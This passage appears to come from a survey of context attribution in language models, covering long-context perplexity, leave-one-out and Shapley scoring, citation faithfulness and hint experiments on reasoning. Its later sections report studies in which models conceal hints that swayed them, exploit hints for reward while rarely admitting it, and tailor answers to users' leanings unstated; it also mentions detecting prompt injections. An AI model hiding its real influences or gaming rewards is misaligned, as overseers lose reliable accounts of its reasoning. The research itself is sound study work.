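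TaBoo improves reliability more than ability. Each model wrote five answers per question, and on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the best of the five was slightly worse with TaBoo for three of the four models. Those models could apparently already find the answer on some attempts, and TaBoo made them give it more often. Some of the improvement may also come from less random sampling, since the comparison did not include a model that always picks its most likely token.

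### What average perplexity hides

If few tokens need distant text, a model can fail on all of them and still have a good average score. For example, in a text of 100 tokens, 95 might need only nearby words and 5 might depend on a fact far back. Model A uses that fact, while Model B doesn't but is slightly better at predicting from nearby words.

| | Probability of each of the 95 tokens | Probability of each of the 5 tokens | Perplexity on all 100 | Perplexity on the 5 |
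|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.94 | 1.11 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.89 | 20 |

Model B has the better perplexity overall but is useless to anyone who needs the fact. It gains only 0.18 nats on each of the 95 local tokens, but that totals 17.1 nats, which is more than the 14.5 it loses on the other 5 tokens at 2.9 nats each.

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) compared models that use attention with models that mix information between tokens by other means. They looked separately at tokens that a model could predict by recalling a word pair from earlier in the text. After "Tim Rice" has appeared once, for example, a later "Tim" suggests "Rice". They counted only pairs that were uncommon in the training data, since a model might have learned the others in training. These recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the perplexity gap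 between attention and the alternatives, on average. Hyena, one of the alternatives, had an overall perplexity of 11.60, against 11.01 for an attention model of similar size (lower is better). On the recall tokens, the figures were 5.00 and 2.16. On all other tokens, Hyena was slightly better, at 12.28 against 12.45.

Recalling a pair doesn't always require reading far back, because the first occurrence may be only a sentence earlier. *Just read twice* (2024) therefore includes a stricter test that counts only rare pairs whose two occurrences are at least 1,024 tokens apart.

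Perplexity can stay steady even when distant text is removed completely. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) gave a model texts up to twice as long as those it had trained on. In one condition, they cropped each text to the training length. In another, they used YaRN, a popular technique that rescales how a model represents positions so that it can accept longer inputs. In both conditions, perplexity stayed steady but the model could not retrieve a sentence placed far from the question. Without further training, YaRN behaved much like cropping, yet someone who looked only at perplexity might have concluded that the model could now read texts twice as long.

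As a remedy, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed LongPPL in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* This measure, mentioned earlier, counts only context-sensitive tokens. To find them, a separate, capable model predicts each token twice, once from the full context and once from the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts if the full context raises its log-probability by more than 2, making it over seven times more probable, and if its log-probability with the full context is above −2, a probability of about 0.14. The second condition excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with all the text. In an analysis of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens met the first condition.

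They then compared both kinds of perplexity, measured on government reports, with various models' scores on three sets of long-context tasks. A good measure should have a correlation near −1, because lower perplexity should go with higher scores:

| Task set | Ordinary perplexity | LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | +0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | +0.33 | −0.84 |

On short texts, by contrast, ordinary perplexity predicts performance well, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*. LongPPL still depends on which model picks the tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model picked them about as well as a 72-billion-parameter one, but the measure stopped distinguishing good models from bad when each model picked its own tokens. This is unsurprising, since a model that doesn't use distant text would find few tokens that benefit from it.

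Fang and colleagues also gave such tokens more weight in training. After 100 steps of this training on books, Llama-2-7B retrieved the right line from a long list 46% of the time, compared with 24% after ordinary training. On the broader LongBench tasks, its score rose only from 26.6 to 27.2.

Choosing better tokens does not fix every problem with perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about most common designs of attention-based model when they copy strings of zeros and ones. If such a model can copy arbitrarily long beginnings of some endless string with certainty, then at long enough lengths there are other strings that it copies wrongly, even though its average loss on them approaches zero as the length grows. For example, a model may copy a thousand zeros correctly but also write a thousand zeros when the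 last digit should be a one. If it gives the correct last digit a probability of 0.001 and is certain of the other 999, its perplexity is 1.007, close to the perfect score of 1. The researchers saw the same tendency in experiments with a small model trained for copying and, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B.

LongPPL would be less prone to this problem because it averages over fewer tokens. But even with a single token to predict, perplexity also depends on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose that two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.75, for a perplexity of 1.66. The other is right 90% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.999, so its few mistakes raise its perplexity to 2.00, a worse score than the less accurate model's.

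*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* found that longer contexts made models more confident in their top choice, whether or not it was correct, and suggests that this may be one reason why perplexity keeps falling as the context grows. A fall in perplexity at very long lengths is therefore not clear evidence that a model has found relevant information that far back.

### Why most of the context still can't go

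Distant text helps prediction a little even on average, so these results don't show that a model could do without most of its context. Averages can also hide cases where distant text helps more. Scheibner and colleagues found that in many kinds of text, prediction keeps improving as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters, or about 2,000 tokens, although in poetry it seemed to level off. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English texts and thought that the benefit of more context levelled off at around 100 characters.

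Tokens that depend on distant text can be rare and still affect many sentences in an answer. If 5% of tokens depend on distant text and are scattered at random, 64% of 20-token sentences contain at least one. In practice such tokens probably cluster, which would lower the share. One wrong name or number can make a sentence wrong, and it can also affect later sentences because the model reads its own output as context.

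Different tokens also need different parts of the context. Suppose a model answers 50 questions about a contract, each about a different clause. Any one clause is irrelevant to 49 of the answers, but deleting it makes the other one wrong. Truncation tests measure how far back the model must read for each prediction, while a whole set of predictions needs all the text that any of them needs.

A system also can't easily determine in advance which parts of the context it will need. Vakilian and colleagues built a detector that works without the next token but needs the model's prediction from the full context. The model therefore has to read everything before the detector can be used to find that the last 32 tokens would have been enough.

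Finally, the last 96 tokens depend on the text before them. A person writing a report remembers the earlier pages and repeats names and facts where a reader will need them. A model does the same when it works through a problem in writing. Vakilian and colleagues found that short contexts were sufficient slightly more often in a model's written reasoning than in their other texts, perhaps because each step restates the results it builds on. An agent could also run on a short context if something kept carrying the necessary facts forward. But a truncation test removes the earlier text only after the recent text exists, and a model that had never read the document would have written a different last 96 tokens.

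## Which passages in the prompt produced this answer?

A truncation test removes everything before a cut-off point, so it can't single out one passage in the middle of a prompt. Leave-one-out scoring can, because it deletes one passage and keeps the rest. It also doesn't depend on the citations that a model writes, which may name passages that had no effect on the answer. The procedure has five steps:

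1. Split the context into passages, such as sentences or paragraphs.
2. Let the model write its response, and keep that response fixed from then on.
3. Run the model over the prompt followed by the response, and add up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens.
4. Delete one passage and compute the same sum for the same response.
5. Subtract the new sum from the original one, restore the passage, and repeat steps 4 and 5 for the next passage.

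With R for the response, Q for the question and C for the context, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of passage s_i as:

score(s_i) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s_i)

The river sentence scores 9.1 nats by this formula.

Keeping the response fixed saves a lot of time, because a model writes an answer one token at a time but can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing answer in a single run. Scoring N passages therefore takes N + 1 runs. However, the score depends on the exact wording. If deleting a passage leads the model to write "4821 is the code" instead of "The code is 4821", the original wording becomes less probable and the passage gets a positive score, although the answer means the same. Under the definition from Worledge and colleagues in the first section, such a passage did not contribute.

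Researchers can also score one statement within a longer response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this by counting only that statement's tokens and leaving the earlier part of the response in place. As a result, the prompt passage that supplied a fact can get a low score for later mentions of it. If a response gives the river's code in its first sentence and repeats it in its last, the model can copy the second mention from the first, so deleting the river sentence from the prompt barely affects the second mention.

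### Random removals and a linear fit

Leave-one-out scoring needs a run for every passage, and a long document may contain hundreds of sentences. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, needs fewer runs because it removes many sentences at once. Each time it keeps a random selection, about half of them on average, and records the probability of the original response. It then converts this probability to a logit:

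logit(p) = log [p / (1 − p)]

A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, but a logit can be any number, which suits a linear model. ContextCite fits a linear model that predicts the logit from the sentences that were present:

predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v_i is 1 if sentence i was in the prompt and 0 if it wasn't. The weight w_i is that sentence's attribution score.

In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and ContextCite used only 32 shortened prompts. Many different sets of weights would fit so few results equally well. ContextCite chooses among them with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most weights to zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and removing both changed the logit by about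 the sum of their separate effects, as a linear model assumes.

One practical use is finding prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document to override the user's request. In tests with two kinds of attack, the hidden instruction scored higher than any other passage more than 95% of the time.

### When a prompt states the same fact twice

As the first section explained, leave-one-out scores are close to zero for a sentence that appears twice. Suppose the model gives the river's code a probability of 0.90 with both copies in the prompt, 0.88 with one and 0.0001 with neither. Each copy then scores ln(0.90/0.88), or about 0.02 nats, while removing both lowers the code's log-probability by 9.1 nats. The sum of the two scores therefore greatly underestimates how much the answer depends on the fact.

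Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, avoid this problem. Imagine adding the passages to an empty prompt one at a time and recording how much each one raises the log-probability of the answer. A passage's Shapley value is its average gain over every possible order:

φ_i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of passages already in the prompt when passage i arrives, and v is the log-probability of the response. For the two copies there are only two orders:

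| Order | Gain from copy A (nats) | Gain from copy B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 9.08 | 0.02 |
| B, then A | 0.02 | 9.08 |
| Average | 4.55 | 4.55 |

Shapley values always add up to the total gain, which is 9.1 nats here. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) makes a similar case for using them to divide royalties for training data. If two copyright owners held nearly identical works, leave-one-out scores would give each almost nothing.

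ContextCite also gives the copies credit, because some of its random prompts contain neither copy. With enough runs and no penalty on the weights, each copy would get a weight of about 5.7 on the logit scale. But a linear model can't represent the fact that either copy is enough, so the best fit in this example predicts a probability of 0.32 for the code when one copy is present, whereas the true probability is 0.88.

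A sentence's Shapley value shrinks as more copies of it appear in the prompt. If ten interchangeable sentences gave the code, each would get about 0.91 nats and rank below a sentence that appeared once and was worth 1 nat. A reader looking for the most important passage could then miss the code.

Some kinds of document often repeat the same fact in several places. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions about long PDFs, where a sentence may, for example, restate a number from a chart. In their main sample, about one question in five depended on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as the correct evidence. In a larger sample, this was true of 14 of 26 questions about financial reports, but only 4% of those about tutorial slides. An AI model identified the copies, and two people who checked part of its work found that it had missed some,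 so the true rates are probably higher.

Yuan and colleagues then hid the evidence from four models. They tested each model on 25 to 32 questions that it had answered correctly and whose evidence had a copy elsewhere in the input. Depending on the model, 76–94% of answers stayed correct when only the marked location was hidden, compared with 20–53% when every known copy was hidden. The samples are small, but the drop was at least 40 percentage points for every model. Answers that stayed correct with all known copies hidden may have come from copies nobody found, stored knowledge or guessing.

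Removing one copy tests whether that copy is necessary, and removing all of them tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Yuan and colleagues point out that neither test shows which copy the model read. Removing all the copies seems better than leave-one-out or Shapley scores for testing whether an answer depends on a document, if software can find the copies. When Yuan and colleagues located copies automatically, hiding them closed 78% of the gap between hiding one location and hiding all the annotated ones.

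### How researchers test attribution scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures of quality. The top-k log-probability drop removes the k highest-scoring passages together and records how far the log-likelihood of the response falls:

top-k drop = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without the top k passages)

A larger drop means the method found passages that mattered more. The linear datamodeling score instead tests how well the attribution scores predict the effect of removing passages at random. For each of many randomly shortened prompts, it adds up the attribution scores of the passages that remain. It then compares the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the response's probabilities under the same prompts, using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

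The choice of k can change which method looks better. Suppose the prompt with two copies of the river sentence also contains a remark that contributes 0.05 nats whatever else is present. Leave-one-out scoring ranks the remark first, and removing it gives a top-1 drop of 0.05. Shapley values rank the copies first, and removing one gives a drop of only 0.02. At k = 2, removing the top two passages gives a drop of 0.07 under leave-one-out, which selects the remark and one copy, and 9.1 under Shapley, which selects both copies.

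The problem also shows up in the linear datamodeling score. The leave-one-out scores of the two copies add up to less than 0.05, so they predict that the remark alone would support the answer better than both copies.

On questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that combine several documents, and news summaries, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out scoring and several methods that need less computation. One of these methods, adding up the attention each sentence receives, worked nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, so attention is an unreliable guide to which passages affect an answer.

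Both quality measures are based on how well a method predicts the effect of deleting text. They don't show that deletion is the right test of use. A passage whose content the model already learned in training will score low on any of these methods.

### Making the scores affordable

Exact Shapley values require a result for every subset of the passages. That is about a million subsets for 20 passages and about 3 × 10²⁹ for the 98 sentences in the Antarctica example. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies Shapley values to retrieved documents and notes that exact computation is feasible only for small numbers of them. One step in its method assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper describes as unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

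Leave-one-out scoring is much cheaper to begin with, and Liu, Kandpal and Raffel combine several ways to speed it up:

- **Reusing earlier results.** The model's internal results for a passage depend only on that passage and the text before it. Deleting passage 60 therefore leaves the results for passages 1 to 59 valid. Storing them saves about half the computation and doesn't change the scores.
- **Paragraphs before sentences.** The method scores whole paragraphs, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and then scores only the sentences in those. For ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, keeping two paragraphs means 10 deletions from the full text and 20 from a text one-fifth as long, instead of 100 from the full text.
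- **A smaller model.** A small model from the same family computes the scores for a response that the large model wrote. The large model can then rescore only the passages that look important.

Together these can make scoring more than 300 times faster, and about 30 times faster than writing the response. The paragraph shortcut assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On the HotpotQA questions, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

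That assumption fails when a sentence is duplicated. If the two copies of the river sentence are in different paragraphs, each paragraph scores close to zero, and the method may discard both before scoring any sentences. If they are in the same paragraph, the paragraph scores 9.1 nats, but the scores of its sentences add up to only about 0.04.

Other methods choose their removals more carefully. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) use the results so far to decide which passages to include next, favouring those that seem to support the response while still trying others. They compared this method with ContextCite and with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets, allowing each 40 runs. On HotpotQA, the new method's top-ranked sentence matched one that people had marked as supporting the answer in 78% of cases,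 compared with 68% for SHAP. On news summaries, the top-1 drop was almost the same for the new method (0.400) and SHAP (0.398). *TracLLM* (2025) speeds up existing methods, including Shapley values, with a guided search through the prompt, and combines scores from several methods to reduce noise.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes exact Shapley values practical to compute by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. For every token in the context, it stores a numerical representation of the text just before that token. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the stored representations closest to that of the text before the answer token, then predicts the next token by a vote among the tokens that followed them. With this kind of predictor, the time needed to compute exact Shapley values grows only with the square of the number of tokens.

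The method improved token-level attribution accuracy by 11–23% on two benchmarks. But its attribution values describe the voting procedure, which never reruns the language model with a passage removed. The procedure can give positive credit only to context tokens identical to the answer token, so a paraphrase of the evidence gets none. The method is therefore useful for locating a number or name in a document, but its values are weak evidence that the model's answer came from there.

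Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that, under one assumption, the number of model runs needed to estimate every leave-one-out score doesn't have to grow with the length of the prompt.

The method replaces deletion with a dial for each passage, which runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully hidden) by reducing the attention the passage can receive. This makes the log-probability of the response a smooth function of all the dials, so backpropagation, the calculation developers use in training, can give the slope for every dial at once. A slope describes only a small turn, and deletion is a full turn, so the method must also measure how the slopes change along the way. There are too many combinations of dials to check separately, so it turns all the dials together in random directions, measures how the slopes respond, and uses the results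 to estimate each passage's score. It computes exact scores for the few passages whose estimates look least reliable.

For an error proportional to ε, the number of runs grows in proportion to:

√log(1/ε) / ε

For ε = 0.01, this is about 215 runs times a fixed constant, whether the prompt has a hundred thousand tokens or a million. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor. The assumption, which they call stability, is that the more complicated interactions between dials shrink quickly. Each run takes more computation than an ordinary one because it computes derivatives, and the method needs access to the model's internal calculations.

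The experiment is much weaker than the theorem. Liaw and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter model on a single prompt with 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer. They correctly identified that passage from the slopes, but then scored it exactly and estimated only the other 11. So the experiment doesn't test whether random directions can recover a large effect. The researchers call it a proof of concept and note that for 12 passages, deleting each one in turn may be faster. The method would also give duplicate passages almost no credit, because it estimates leave-one-out scores.

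### Telling use from relevance

One way to guess which documents a model used, with less computation, is to measure how closely each one matches the question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Laws of Context Allocation*. They built sets of documents in which exactly two contained correct answers, a different one in each, and up to 22 others were padding. They measured how well various scores separated the two from the padding using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer-bearing document scores higher than a randomly chosen padding document. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

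When the prompt held 24 documents and the padding came from unrelated questions, word overlap (a standard search score called BM25) and similarity to the question both scored close to 1, while leave-one-out scored 0.829. Matching the topic was enough for word overlap and similarity to do well in this test. When the padding was on the same topic but contained no answer, leave-one-out did better. With three documents, it scored 0.876, compared with 0.444 for word overlap and 0.484 for similarity. With 24 documents, it still scored 0.824.

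This is good evidence against testing attribution methods with unrelated padding. It is less direct evidence that leave-one-out measures which documents the model used, because the labels record which documents contained an answer, whether or not they affected the response. Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared their scores with an AI judge's assessments of which documents supported each response. Leave-one-out and a similarity score tracked these assessments equally well overall, but leave-one-out was better at identifying the main source.

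They also tested documents that repeat one another's answers, where leave-one-out should work poorly. The documents leave-one-out ranked highest covered 79% of the designed set of answers, compared with about 65% for a random ranking, an improvement of 14 percentage points. ContextCite's improvement was 11 points. Real documents that share an answer are rarely as interchangeable as two copies of one sentence, which may be why leave-one-out did better here than the river example would suggest.

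To count how many documents a model used, Liu, Wang and colleagues divide the drop in log-likelihood by the number of tokens in the response, set negative scores to zero, and convert the rest to shares that add up to 1. A document counts as used if its share exceeds a threshold. In their ordinary retrieval setup, a model received the same five documents for each of five sampled answers, and on average 2.89 of the five counted as used. This count includes any document used in at least one of the five answers, so the average for a single answer cannot be higher and is probably lower.

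The paper's best-known number is a "width elasticity" of −0.68. It describes the fraction of the supplied documents that count as used:

fraction used ∝ (number of documents)^−0.68

With an elasticity of −0.68, doubling the number of documents multiplies the fraction that the model uses by 2^−0.68, or about 0.624. The number of documents used still rises by about 25%, because 2 × 0.624 is about 1.25.

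On ordinary search results, the elasticity ranged from −0.43 to −0.67, depending on how much the documents repeated one another. In the set with no duplicate answers, the fraction of documents used fell from 0.561 with 2 documents to 0.204 with 24, while the number used rose from about 1.1 to 4.9.

There are good reasons to doubt Liu, Wang and colleagues' claim that this decline is a law caused by a fundamental limit on attention. If a question needs exactly two documents, a model that ideally uses those two and ignores the rest has an elasticity of −1, which is steeper than −0.68. The counting method also pushes the elasticity down. Because the shares add up to 1, a fixed threshold of 0.2, for example, would never allow more than five documents to count, however many the prompt contained. In a separate check that compared deleting a document with replacing it by neutral text, the elasticities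 were only −0.104 and −0.112, so the value depends heavily on how the researchers calculate it. The main experiments used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The fraction used plausibly declines in other models too, but the exponent may differ.

The supposed law implies that one wide prompt should be replaced with many narrow ones. One response based on 24 documents found 25% of the known correct answers, while twelve responses, each based on two new documents, together found 40%. However, twelve responses have more room to mention possible answers, and the measure doesn't penalise wrong ones. In another test, Liu, Wang and colleagues asked the model to list every supported interpretation in a single response to all 24 documents, and let that response be as long as the twelve combined. It found 38%, so most of the apparent advantage of narrow prompts seems to come from the extra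 room to answer.

### Claims and conversations

A single sentence can contain several facts, and several documents can state the same fact. *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores claims instead of passages. It extracts a list of distinct claims from the retrieved documents, gives the model this list as context, and measures how much removing each claim lowers the model's confidence in the answer. If the extraction works well, a fact that appears in three documents appears only once in the list, which avoids the problem with duplicates.

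GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 wrote the answers, but they don't provide the token probabilities that the method needs. Shomee and colleagues therefore computed the probabilities with open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The scores show which claims make the answer more probable for one of these smaller models, and GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 may have relied on different claims.

Long conversations contain duplicates that the model wrote itself. Suppose an AI agent reads the river's code in a file, copies it into its notes, and uses it twenty steps later. Deleting the file's text while keeping the notes barely changes the final answer, so leave-one-out attributes the answer to the notes.

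*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces chains of influence backwards from a model's statement. It finds the earlier turns that most influenced the statement, then repeats this for any of those turns that the model wrote. When it reaches the output of a software tool, it continues from the model's request for that output. It stops at text from the user or the system's instructions.

In one example, an airline's AI agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Ordinary attribution gives its highest score to a message that confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. The recursive method traces the statement back to the health reason the customer gave and to the user ID that led the agent to the booking record.

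Tang and colleagues tested the method on 3,970 statements from 685 conversations. Applying attribution once found 11–38% of the original sources, and applying it recursively found 82–94%. The gain is this large partly because the task asks for the whole chain, so a method that correctly identifies only the last link scores low. AI models produced the reference chains, and people reviewed a sample. Tang and colleagues mostly used attention to find the links, but many of the conversations came from a different model than the one whose attention they read. For those conversations, the chain shows where the information was available earlier but doesn't establish that the original model took it from there.

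## Can a model say which parts of its prompt it used?

Most people who read a model's answer have to rely on the model's own account of what it used, because they cannot delete passages from its prompt and run it again. This account can come from citations attached to the answer or from the reasoning that many models write before answering, which may mention what influenced them. A model generates both the same way it generates the rest of its text, so neither is a log of what happened inside it. Researchers check these accounts by changing the prompt and comparing the effect with the account.

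### Citations added after the fact

A citation is correct if the source supports the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls it faithful if the source also influenced the claim. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents and puts them in the prompt. Suppose a model writes from stored knowledge that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds a document that agrees and cites it. The paper calls this post-rationalization. The citation is correct but not faithful, and the text is the same as if the model had taken the answer from the document.

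Researchers tested the citations of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model first answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked again. The phrase alone is not evidence for anything, so a model that cites the altered document is probably just matching words. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

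These figures don't show how many of the citations the added phrase caused. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) ran a similar test on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control without the phrase. The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. With the phrase added, the model cited these documents somewhere in its new answer 79–90% of the time. Without the phrase, the rate was 100% because the researchers had chosen documents that the model had cited.

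The control rate is zero for relevant but uncited documents, so the whole effect comes from the phrase. The model cited the altered document for the claim 14.0% and 14.8% of the time on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions about other web text. In one case, it had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

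The citation format may explain part of the gap between 57% and about 14%. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add a citation to the altered document and keep the one to the original. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so their model had to drop the original to cite the altered document.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but their test measures how often a few added words can redirect a citation. The model's first citation, to the passage about Ledger, may well have been faithful. They acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite one that now contains the words of its claim. Still, if a citation changes while the answer stays the same, it is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

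Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to make it better at saying which parts of its prompt it used. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. None was detectably better than the original, although the study could probably have detected a change of about 7 percentage points. All the models received fixed passages, so the agents might behave differently when they search for themselves.

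### Rewarding citations that pass a removal test

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, train a model to cite better by using its own probabilities as the reward. For a statement r, a context C and a set of cited sentences E:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The reward is the sum of two scores. The first is how far the statement's log-probability falls when the cited sentences are removed, and the second is the change in its log-probability when only those sentences remain. The log-probability under the full context appears in both scores with opposite signs, so it cancels.

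Suppose a prompt contains the river sentence and the lake sentence, the model answers 4821, and only the river sentence affects that answer's probability. Citing only the river sentence gives a reward of 9.1 nats, the same as that sentence's leave-one-out score, and citing only the lake sentence gives −9.1. But citing both also gives 9.1, so the reward doesn't discourage unnecessary citations.

Chuang and colleagues had to deal with this tendency in training. For each statement, the model proposed ten sets of citations, and they kept the one with the highest reward, normally excluding sets that cited more than 384 tokens. They then trained the model on pairs of answers that differed only in their citations, with the selected set marked as better. Because the selected sets tended to be longer, they added random nearby sentences to the rejected ones to even out the lengths. Without this step,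 the average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens, and citation quality on HotpotQA fell below its level before training.

With the lengths balanced, SelfCite raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.9, and choosing the best of ten citations from the trained model raised it to 79.1. Citation F1 combines how fully and how precisely the cited sentences support the answer. The score is based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited text supports each statement, so it measures whether citations are correct, not whether they are faithful. The reward does test whether a passage influenced the answer, but it can be close to zero when the model already learned the passage's content in training. Trinh and colleagues found the same problem in other attribution methods.

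### Does the reasoning mention the hint?

Written reasoning may be more informative than a citation, because a model can write that it relied on something it would never cite, such as a user's opinion. Researchers test this with a hint experiment:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
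4. Count how many of those cases mention the hint in the reasoning.

The admission rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. Adding a hint is a leave-one-out test in reverse, so the researchers have independent evidence that the hint mattered.

The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which used six kinds of hint and two sets of exam-style questions, MMLU and the harder GPQA. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the answers that the hint had influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. In a separate experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints to earn rewards, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

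Young repeated the main experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, attributed for example to a Stanford professor or to an answer key obtained without authorisation. The hints written as text changed 10,276 answers, and the models mentioned them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model used explained little of the variation.

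Some of these switches probably had nothing to do with what the hint said. Any added sentence can change the answer to a question that a model finds difficult, and some of those changes will match the hinted option by chance. In those cases, reasoning that doesn't mention the hint isn't leaving anything out. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so we can't tell from the data how often this happened.

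DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double what Anthropic had found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the two studies judged the reasoning differently. The last of these can matter a great deal. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) judged the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for telltale phrases gave an admission rate of 74.4%. Sending the cases it missed to a panel of three language models raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint, gave 69.7%. The difference depended on the kind of hint:

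| Hint | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Most of the disagreement over the professor hint concerns reasoning that mentions the professor but then presents some other argument as decisive. A reader who wants to know what was in the prompt would probably count that as an admission, but one who wants to know why the model chose its answer might not. How admissions are counted also changes the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by the phrase search and panel, but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4.

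People who see only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Influences that arrive through a tool

AI agents receive much of their context from emails, files and search results rather than from the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the source of context affects what a model mentions in its reasoning. Fifteen open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, answered questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The prompt also revealed the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and either as a plain summary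 or through raw material such as emails.

Among the answers that matched the user's leanings, the researchers then counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, such decisions appeared less often when the text came from a tool than when the same text came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Explicit decisions were also less common when the model received raw material than when it received a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user and tool by at most 7 points.

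However, an answer can match a preference by coincidence. Each side was the preferred one equally often, so a model that always took the same side would match half the time, and the observed match rates were 43–58%. The researchers reduced this problem by dropping cases where the model had taken a firm position without the cue. But if preferences in tool results influence models less, part of the gap may come from coincidental matches, where the model had no tailoring to report.

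Reasoning can also be unfaithful when no cue has been planted in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions, such as when a model changes its line of reasoning to argue for incompatible conclusions. It reports that models trained to reason at length have fewer problems but are not entirely faithful.

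### Is an unmentioned hint evidence of false reasoning?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint experiments don't distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A model's computation involves many influences, and a short written explanation has to leave some out. A hint could therefore influence the written reasoning without being mentioned in it.

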